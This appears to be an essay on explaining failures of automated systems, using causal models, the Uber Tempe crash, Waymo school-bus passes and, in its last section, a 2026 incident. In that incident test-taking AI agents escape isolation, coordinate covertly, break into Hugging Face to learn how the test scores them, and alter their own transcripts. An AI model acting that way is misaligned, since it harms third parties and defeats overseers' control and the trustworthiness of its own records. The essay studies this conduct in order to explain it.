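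The dragging shows why this distinction is useful. A tester would need to combine the misclassification, the map error and a person under the car to reproduce it, but an engineer would need to change only one of the three to avoid it. With the timer installed, however, an engineer who corrected the misclassification would also have to remove the timer, even though it played no part in the crash. Preventing another failure can therefore require changing something that did not cause the first one.

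Finding these sets takes a lot of computing, because each extra obstacle doubles the number of possible sets. To reduce this work, Elimelech and colleagues first remove obstacles at random many times to see which removals change the outcome. They then give each obstacle a degree of *responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest outcome-changing set that contains it. An obstacle that changes the outcome by itself scores 1, and one that does so only together with another scores 1/2. The algorithm adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the same crash occurs, then discards any that aren't needed to reproduce it.

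The test covered 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The figures below are medians. The faster search includes 200 random trials.

| Obstacles on the track | Simulations, trying every set | Simulations, faster search | Obstacles in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 3 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 3 |

The faster search was slower on simple tracks, where the random trials took more time than they saved. It found an explanation of the smallest possible size for every crash, although the method does not guarantee this.

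For necessary explanations, Yaacov and colleagues start with the full track and remove obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes. They tested this on 1,500 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles, using LiteRacer and a more realistic simulator, MetaDrive. The search always averaged fewer simulations than trying every set, but the reduction varied a lot. On one LiteRacer track the average fell from 264 to 60, and on one MetaDrive track only from 340 to 324.

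They also used necessary explanations to find small changes to a scene that would prevent the crash, moving only the obstacles in the explanation. With 400 simulations per crash, this worked every time in LiteRacer. Moving obstacles at random also worked every time, but it made larger changes. On one kind of track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 1.03 for random moves and 0.42 for moves guided by the explanation. In MetaDrive the method also succeeded more often than the alternatives. One limitation is that a change only has to prevent the original crash, so a car that misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 8 can count as a success.

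These simulated tracks are much simpler than the scene of the San Francisco crash at Fifth and Market. The obstacles stand still, and the researchers can remove one without affecting the others. If someone removed the Nissan from the San Francisco crash, the woman would have walked on, and the oncoming drivers might have braked. The simulations also have no chance variation, so the same scene always produces the same crash, and researchers can use hundreds of reruns to settle a question they couldn't settle from one log.

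The bigger difference is that both papers consider only obstacles as possible causes and do not look inside the car's controller, so their explanations can never include a mislabelled map or a collision mistaken for a side impact. Cruise could use their methods to identify dangerous scenes, but its engineers would still have to examine the controller to find out why those scenes are dangerous. Elimelech and colleagues plan to use models that represent how events unfold over time.

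### Who chooses the variables?

A critic might object that all these answers depend on what the modeller decides to include. The timer shows that this is a serious problem. Suppose another modeller leaves out $Q$ and writes

$$D = (P \text{ OR } T) \text{ AND } U.$$

In this model, the car drags somebody under the same conditions as in the first. But this model has no $Q$ to hold at 0, so the misclassification by itself fails AC2 and is only part of a cause, together with a timer that never acted.

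One reply is that people can use evidence to criticise a choice of variables. The car's log would show whether the timer had acted, and only the model with $Q$ can represent that fact. This reply works well for steps inside a machine but helps less with conditions that nobody thought to question. The original model had no variable for the rule that let the car move after a collision without a remote operator's approval. If $A$ is 1 when the car has that rule, the equation becomes $P = C \text{ AND } B \text{ AND } A$, and the rule is an actual cause too. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff, and suggests that complaints about cars blocking traffic may explain why it didn't. Adding $A$ leaves $C$ and $B$ as causes, so the smaller model was correct about them but incomplete.

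But there is no obvious place to stop adding variables. The woman's decision to cross and Cruise's decision to run the car without a safety driver would also qualify. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, accepts that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and proposes adding a theory of what normally happens. People could then pick out whatever departed from the normal, as the experts did when they blamed Mackie's house fire on a short circuit. This makes the map error a better candidate for the cause than the presence of a road.

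People disagree about what is normal. In Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise employees describe tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a vehicle to hit a pedestrian and throw her into another lane. A theory of defaults can't settle this disagreement, but records of earlier crashes might.

Another reply is to stop looking for a single correct list of variables. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of causality is the right one, and that the best he can do is show that it is useful. The same may be true of a choice of variables. Yaacov and colleagues don't let their algorithm remove the obstacle that the car hit, because removing it would always prevent the crash and teach them nothing. Similarly, an engineer at Cruise could ignore the Nissan's driver, because the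 company can't retrain him. The police, who had a different purpose, found him most at fault.

Investigators can reasonably choose variables to suit their purpose if they say what they leave out. Exponent did this when it stated that Cruise's overall safety systems and culture were beyond the scope of its work. The causes it lists therefore include a mislabelled lane edge, but not the decision to let a car drive on after hitting somebody.

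## The Uber crash of March 2018: explanation by organisation and oversight

Exponent's engineers left Cruise's safety culture out of their analysis, but federal investigators had made Uber's their main subject after an earlier crash. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car being tested by Uber's driverless-car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

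Few failures of an AI system have as full a public record as the Uber crash, though the technology is now old. Most of that record is in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame.

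### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9.58 pm the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing the road from the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
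|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though she is now partly in the car's lane |
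| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software tracked the victim until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate where she was heading, so it usually predicted that she would stay put. When it kept the label of vehicle or bicycle a little longer, it predicted that she would continue along her lane. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators often met people doing so and had trained for it.

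With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that a collision was coming. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that a false alarm wouldn't make the car brake violently. The operator could use that second to take over, but the car didn't alert her. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late to prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

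The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Before the one-second wait began, the sensors had been detecting her for more than four seconds, but the software still hadn't recognised that she was walking across the road. That failure was more important than the wait. Uber also limited how quickly the car could increase its braking, and a rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once, within that limit, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

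### The NTSB's list of causes

The NTSB decided that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

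The software's errors aren't in this list. The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes and concentrated on what Uber had done to stop them from hurting anyone.

Uber had removed two safeguards. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also used two operators per car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars, and provided a tablet to make the recording easier.

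A lone operator in a car that nearly always drives well is likely to stop paying attention. The NTSB calls this *automation complacency* and cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced a way to analyse accidents like this one in 2004, called the *Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes*, or STAMP. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines at each level have to keep the level below within safe limits. An accident happens when that control is inadequate, even if nothing breaks. At Tempe, the braking software did what Uber had designed it to do.

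A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a picture of what it is controlling, and feedback to keep that picture accurate. If the sensor in a thermostat set to 20 degrees sticks at 21, the boiler stays off and the house keeps getting colder, even though the boiler works. In STAMP, people and organisations can fail in the same way, by acting sensibly on a false picture.

The investigation method based on STAMP is CAST (*Causal Analysis based on System Theory*). Investigators first identify the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it, then draw the control structure. For each controller, they ask what it did and why that seemed reasonable given the information available. Finally, they look for problems that involve several levels, such as poor communication or a gradual loss of safeguards.

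Here is a simple version for Tempe, using the NTSB's facts.

| Level | What it controlled | What it assumed | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Steering, speed and braking | That Herzberg would stay still or follow a lane | Her earlier positions, and whether the operator was watching |
| Operator | Taking over from the software | Probably that the car would cope | A warning when the emergency began |
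| Managers | The operators' conduct | That rules and training kept operators off their phones | Regular checks of the video |
| Company | The car's design and the rules for testing | That an attentive operator would catch the software's mistakes | A safety department to test that assumption |
| State of Arizona | Testing on public roads | That ordinary traffic law was enough if someone sat in the car | Any account of how Uber managed the risks |

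The evidence for what each level assumed is weaker than the rest, because people rarely write down what they take for granted. But the table shows that Uber designed the software to rely on the operator in emergencies, while the software's usual reliability encouraged the operator to leave the driving to it. This circular reliance is easy to miss in any one row.

The managers did receive some feedback. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. But it usually checked the video only after somebody reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and Uber gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

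### Eight methods, one crash

In 2019, *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, applied CAST and seven other methods to the Tempe crash. The aim was to recommend one of them for a possible national body to investigate road accidents in the UK.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, a timeline for each person and machine | The order of events, from the car leaving the garage to the emergency call | Management, regulators and government |
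| Fault tree | Immediate causes, and reasons for the operator's inattention such as working alone | Interactions between causes |
| Bow-tie, which puts threats on one side of a hazard and consequences on the other | Six threats, and the defences that failed to stop them | Policy and regulation |
| HFACS, a checklist of human and organisational failures | Too many tasks for one driver, and Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour | Government and regulators |
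| FRAM, a map of how tasks depend on one another | Seven of 13 tasks that went differently from what safety required | Government and regulators |
| EAST, which maps tasks, information and relationships | Missing warnings, and no monitoring of the driver's alertness | Clarity, as the diagrams can be complex |
| CAST | Failures of control at every level, including Volvo's permission to disable its braking system | Complicated human and organisational factors |
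| AcciMap, a chart of decisions and events at each level of society | 39 decisions, actions and events | How safety declined over time |

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap because it covered every level and was easy to use. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), the report behind the study, says the comparison relied on expert judgement. One set of criteria came from Jens Rasmussen, the safety researcher whose ideas AcciMap was built on, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap's good score on those criteria is unsurprising. For most of the methods, they found little evidence that different analysts would reach the same results.

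The comparison also shows that applying eight methods to the same facts doesn't check whether those facts are correct. The NTSB hadn't finished its investigation, so Stanton and colleagues relied on its short preliminary report and the news. They describe the road as unlit and recommend better lighting, but the NTSB later found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. They also say that the car detected a need for emergency braking and that Uber's engineers had disabled it. This confuses Volvo's braking system, which was off, with Uber's own software, which delayed its response and then did not apply hard braking.

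Another problem with the fault tree is that it contains only AND gates, which Stanton and colleagues chose because they were describing a real event. Read literally, this means that removing any one cause would have prevented the crash, including the eight-hour shifts or the small, unlit sign telling pedestrians to cross elsewhere. But the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, and nobody knows whether Herzberg would have obeyed a brighter sign. Shift lengths and signs may be reasonable to improve, but the tree shows them as causes just as certain as the operator's phone.

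### Why this rather than that?

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but its report is mostly about Uber. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel offered a way to reconcile explanations that seem to compete. He argued that an explanation tells us why one thing happened rather than another, and that people often misunderstand each other because they have different alternatives in mind. In his best-known example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than shops.

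Garfinkel also discusses a driver who speeds round a bend and hits a stalled truck. A friend tells him that he wouldn't have crashed if he had driven more slowly. He replies that he also wouldn't have crashed if he had skipped breakfast, because he would have passed the spot before the truck got there. Both statements are true, but a man who skips breakfast and still speeds is likely to crash on some other day. Speeding therefore explains why he crashed at all, whereas eating breakfast explains only why he had this particular crash.

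For Tempe, we can separate at least three questions:

- Why did the car hit Herzberg, rather than stopping in time? The operator was looking at her phone, and the software didn't predict Herzberg's path.
- Why was one person's inattention enough to kill somebody, rather than a lapse that someone or something else made up for? Uber had removed the second operator, and Volvo's emergency braking was off.
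- Why could an operator watch television on a public road, rather than losing her job the first time she tried it? Uber hardly ever looked at its video.

The operator's conduct answers the first question but not the third. The fact that Uber rarely checked its video doesn't explain why this operator chose to watch a show on this evening.

Sally Haslanger builds on Garfinkel's work in *What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2016). She understands a structure as a set of related positions, each of which limits what the person in it can do or makes some choices more attractive than others. In one of her examples, a couple have a baby and can't afford childcare. The woman earns less than the man, as women often do, so she gives up her job. She has good reasons of her own, but they don't explain why so many women make the same choice. To explain that, we need to look at pay, childcare and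 a mother's position in relation to both.

The Uber operator sat alone at night, watching a car that rarely needed help on a route she had already completed 73 times in self-driving mode. A camera pointed at her, but no one was likely to watch the video. Anyone in her position would have been tempted to look at something else. This supports the general claim that such conditions tend to make people stop watching the road, but it doesn't establish that they caused her to stop, since other operators may have kept watching under the same conditions.

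### Wise after the event

One objection to structural explanations is that investigators who know about a death can find something wrong with any organisation. The NTSB criticised Uber for not carrying out its own drug-testing policy, and said this showed an inadequate safety culture. But it found that drugs played no part in the operator's behaviour. If it had inspected a company that hadn't had a crash, it might have found missing drug tests there too.

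Uber's record before March 2018 also gave little reason to expect a death, at least to a manager who looked only at the figures. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016. Another vehicle had hit Uber's in 33 of them, and none of the other four injured a pedestrian. The fleet had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

The best way to answer the objection about hindsight is to consider which criticisms someone could have made the day before the crash. Uber already knew that operators used their phones and that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It could also have known about a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, in which a driver had relied too much on his car's automation. After investigating that crash, the NTSB had recommended that six carmakers develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Criticism of Uber for not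 guarding against these risks therefore doesn't depend on hindsight. Criticism of the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions may depend on hindsight, because the evidence doesn't show whether anyone at Uber had seen the rule cause trouble before.

### Which factors made a difference?

A more serious objection is that investigators often list a factor as a cause without showing that it affected the outcome. The evidence is much stronger for some of the factors at Tempe than for others.

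| Factor | Evidence that changing it would have prevented the crash |
|---|---|
| Operator's inattention | Braking and visibility tests suggest that an attentive driver had 2 to 4 seconds in which to start responding |
| Volvo's braking switched off | In Volvo's simulations, the system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three |
| Software's design | In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her |
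| Only one operator | Argument, but no test |
| Rare checks of the video | Argument, but no test |
| No safety department or safety plan | Argument, but no test |
| Arizona's lack of oversight | Argument, but no test |

Even the simulations have weaknesses. Volvo assumed in its simulation that its sensors would work perfectly, though an independent British test on a closed track, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, gave similar results. Uber tested all the changes in a new version of its software together, so its simulation can't show which change mattered, just as rolling back a whole version can't.

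The organisational factors are harder to test because they affect the outcome through several uncertain steps. Suppose, for example, that the operator watched television on one shift in five, and that a supervisor had checked one random shift a month. Over the five months before the crash, the chance of catching her would have been

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

With a weekly check, the chance of catching her would have been about 99%. But if she did it for the first time that evening, no earlier check would have caught her. These figures are invented. Uber's old recordings might have provided real ones, but the NTSB doesn't report an analysis of her earlier shifts.

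Comparing similar organisations can also help. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as Cruise, used two safety drivers when Uber had cut back to one. This shows that using two was practical, but not that it would have prevented the crash. Deaths in test cars are far too rare for a comparison of death rates. Phone use is much more common, and Uber could have taken a random sample of trips from before and after it removed the second safety driver, and counted how often the driver looked at a phone. Other things may have changed that autumn too, but this would have been better evidence than the 18 violations, which Uber found mostly by following up reports.

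Structural explanations also make testable predictions. If the operator's position made inattention likely, replacing her would not have solved the problem for long. The 18 other violations fit this prediction. So do the Williston crash and another in Culver City, California, in January 2018, where the NTSB also blamed inattention and overreliance on automation. Those two crashes support the claim that people tend to become inattentive when they have to watch a machine that rarely fails. They don't particularly support the claim about Uber's safety culture, because the drivers didn't work for Uber.

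After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, kept Volvo's braking system on and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes were a weak further test of this explanation because Uber also limited its test cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Several years without a death there would have shown very little about the other changes. Uber sold the division at the end of 2020.

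### Where does the explanation stop?

Every arrangement has earlier causes, so a structural explanation can always be extended. Uber used one operator partly to run more cars, and Stanton and colleagues note that companies were competing to be first with a fully driverless car. They also report that Uber had planned to test in California but lost its vehicle registrations there in a permit dispute, and that Arizona's governor then encouraged it to test in his state. Their AcciMap extends up to the lack of international standards.

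The NTSB's explanation stops sooner. It made recommendations to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and an association of state motor vehicle officials, all of which could act on them, and this is a practical reason to stop there. NHTSA, for instance, invited developers to report on their safety measures but did not require it. By late 2019, 16 had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to make the reports compulsory and evaluate them.

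Garfinkel's contrasts provide a less arbitrary limit. If the question is why Uber didn't catch operators using their phones, the lack of video checks answers it, and the race between companies adds little. The governor's decisions are relevant, and the operator's phone is not, if the question is why Arizona's roads had such tests with no safety review. Leveson advises investigators not to search for a single root cause. That seems right for prevention, but investigators must still choose which question to ask, and two of them can choose differently.

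### Whose fault was it?

Structural explanations can also seem to excuse everybody. Stanton and colleagues' chart includes 19 people and organisations, and if all of them contributed, it may look as if none is to blame. The legal process still distinguished between Uber and the operator. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

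The structural explanation shows why operators tended to become distracted, but not that this operator couldn't help it. She knew that she had to watch the road. She later told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data contradict this. Her guilt doesn't show that Uber had done enough. A control structure can make responsibility more specific, because it shows who had the power to check the videos or keep a second operator. It can't determine what punishment anyone deserves, since that also depends on what they knew and what the law required.

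### School buses in Austin

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and showing its stop sign. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2,000 of Waymo's driverless taxis after a video from Atlanta showed one of them driving around a stopped bus as children got off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year in August.

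Waymo treated this as a software problem. It finished updating its cars by 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. But the district said that five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo had notified it of a software change, and the district reported more passes after the update was complete. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

If Waymo had found the only cause and repaired it fully, the violations should have stopped. Their return doesn't prove the first diagnosis was wrong, because Waymo may have found one of several faults that lead to the same mistake, or the repair may have worked in most situations but not all. To tell how much the update helped, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. Suppose they met 2,000 before the update and illegally passed 14, or 7 in every 1,000. If they then met 1,000 and passed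 7, the update achieved nothing. If they met 7,000 and passed 7, it prevented six out of seven violations, and Waymo had probably found an important cause but not the only one.

One later violation points to a cause outside the driving software. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A better bus detector might have made the query unnecessary, but an explanation that covers only the detector would leave out the human assistant's error.

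CAST would treat the assistant as another controller. An investigator would ask what the assistant could see on the screen, how quickly they had to answer, whether the car could have checked the answer against its own cameras, and how often other assistants had got the same question wrong. Retraining that person might be enough if the mistake was due to their carelessness, but other assistants will keep making it if a poor picture or pressure to answer quickly made it likely.

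## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: explaining the conduct of AI agents from records

An investigator would have to ask Waymo's remote assistant why they gave the wrong answer. But AI agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, so anyone with the right records can read what an agent wrote just before it went wrong. In August 2026, three outside researchers used such records to investigate a much larger failure, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers.

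The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. In July OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, intending each to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to exchange messages through an internal service they all used, and about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. Some agents got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the message board's users joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they reached internal systems and copied private data.

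These events are well documented, but it is harder to explain why agents that each had a separate test to pass ended up attacking a company together.

### Two companies with the same clues

Historians and political scientists often have to explain events that happened only once, and one of their methods is *process tracing*. They work out what each hypothesis predicts they will find in the record, then look for it. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are rival hypotheses and $E$ is a clue, then

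$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If both hypotheses predict the clue equally well, the ratio is 1 and the clue makes no difference, however striking it looks.

Strong clues led OpenAI to identify its own agents as the attackers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

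The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose OpenAI's staff had thought there was a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Suppose also that the chance of finding matching credentials was 90% if it was the same incident and 1 in 10,000 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 9,000, so finding a match raises the odds to about 91 to 1. Clues about why the agents did it are much weaker evidence than matching credentials.

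### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to hide their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done anything worse, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation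 had worked.

OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased many other passages. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

Wijk and colleagues' two main sets of records were a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Agents had altered small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, and the researchers can't rule out larger changes that they didn't notice.

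### Which agents got into the sample

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Like a collection of incident reports, this sample couldn't show what share of agents took part or how the agents that took part differed from those that didn't.

The set of 285 transcripts turned out to be a poor sample even of the intruders. Wijk and colleagues took 15 random messages about the attack and could trace only three to agents in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and could trace 25%. On the third visit, OpenAI therefore searched that week's ExploitGym transcripts for the message board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

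This search selected agents that had come into contact with the board, regardless of what they did afterwards. It therefore included agents that read about the intrusion and stayed out of it, so the investigators could calculate what share joined. About 58% of all agents on the board joined the intrusion. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the intrusion began, over 90% joined. The overall share is lower, presumably because some agents had finished before the intrusion began.

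The larger set of transcripts also showed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of two agents, one of which had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators had taken it for a stage in a joint project. With only the first transcripts, an investigator might have reported a plan with phases and missed that one agent was organising much of the work.

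The later sample still leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board. An investigator can use the sample to study why agents on the board joined the intrusion, but not why some agents found the board and most didn't.

### A hundred messages and their authors

To check how complete the later set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had AI tools search every transcript for the author. The tools found the exact action that had posted 93 of them. For six more they found the agent but not the action, mostly because part of its transcript was missing. They couldn't find the author of the remaining one. (The published breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, so it probably counts one twice.)

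The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 messages barely supports this. If the true share were exactly 95%, the chance of finding so few messages without an author would be only 4%. But the check depends on the AI tools having matched messages to authors correctly, and it covers only agents that posted on this board. A few agents also communicated in other ways.

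An investigator tracing a process also needs to know the order of events. The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off.

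With these times they could sometimes tell whether one agent had copied another. On the evening of 9 July, an agent set up a mailbox, a separate place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent set one up too. If it had copied the first, its transcript should show it looking at that mailbox. Instead, its reasoning described a mailbox as something that wasn't yet the custom and that it might introduce, so it probably had the idea independently. Later, a third agent looked at another agent's mailbox seven minutes after it was set up and then wrote that it would follow the new custom, which is clear evidence of copying.

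### What were the agents looking for?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym would score them, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The difference affects how to prevent a repeat, since hiding the answers better won't stop agents that are trying to learn how they will be scored.

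The best clue is that, days before the intrusion, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test expected. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a second check of their transcripts would fail any agent that hadn't got its answer in the intended way. So they had a strong reason to want information about the scoring, and less reason to want the answers.

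The table below compares the two hypotheses. The clues are real, but the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Clue | Probability if they mainly wanted scoring information | Probability if they mainly wanted answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| They could already produce the expected answers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| They copied private data about similar tests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Activity fell sharply on 12 July | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
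| They wrote about the scorer when they joined | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |

Many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment that night, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Activity would therefore have fallen whether or not the agents had given up after learning nothing about the scoring, so the fall doesn't show whether they did.

If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the four clues together make the first 12 times as likely as the second. Halving the two useful ratios reduces this to 3 times. Counting the last clue again for every agent that mentioned the scorer would overstate the evidence, because the agents had been reading the same message board, and agents repeating an idea they read there provide much less evidence than agents who each thought of it independently.

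Wijk and colleagues also used AI tools to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
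| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons, so these counts do little to distinguish the hypotheses. When the tools were limited to one main reason per agent, they labeled about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or other attempts. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives are often ambiguous, and they didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

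It isn't obvious what it means for an agent to have a motive, but we can define one without assuming that the agent feels anything. An agent joined the intrusion in order to learn about the scorer if it would have stayed out had it already known how the scorer worked. By this definition, an agent with two sufficient reasons may have neither as its motive, since without one it would have joined for the other. The same problem arises when two rules both order a car to pull over. But OpenAI could test for a motive defined this way by telling new agents exactly how it will score them and counting how many still join.

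OpenAI hadn't used the check that the agents were worried about, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. If they had known this, many might have done so and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have had excellent test results and might not have realized that anything was wrong.

The labels also give little information about how the intrusion began. Two days before the rush to join, the agent that had set up the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at similar tests. It thought the dataset might be useful and asked the other agents for credentials. OpenAI's explanation may therefore fit the start of the intrusion better than the conduct of the agents that joined later.

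### Do agents mean what they write?

All of this assumes that an agent's written reasoning is some evidence of why it acted. One reason to think so is that the agents wrote openly about breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If the agents had written their reasoning to impress readers, we would expect it to make them look better. OpenAI also tries to avoid training models on the content of their reasoning, which makes them less likely to learn to disguise it. A search of the transcripts found no agent planning to falsify its reasoning.

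An agent's reasoning can be candid and still misstate why the agent acted. A model that has learned to write a justification before acting may write one that has little to do with what it does next. Some agents joined the attack almost at once, with little deliberation, and many had no clear idea of how it would help them. If an agent joined mainly because hundreds of others had, it might not write that down, and the labels would understate imitation. Even when the reasoning was plain to the agent, it was often in a shorthand that the investigators couldn't fully interpret.

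One way to judge an agent's written reasons is to compare them with its conduct. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another refused on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea. Yet the agent that refused had itself found the first working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, so its scruples had not kept it from contributing to the intrusion. Across the transcripts, ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, so an agent's stated goals would have predicted its behaviour better than its misgivings.

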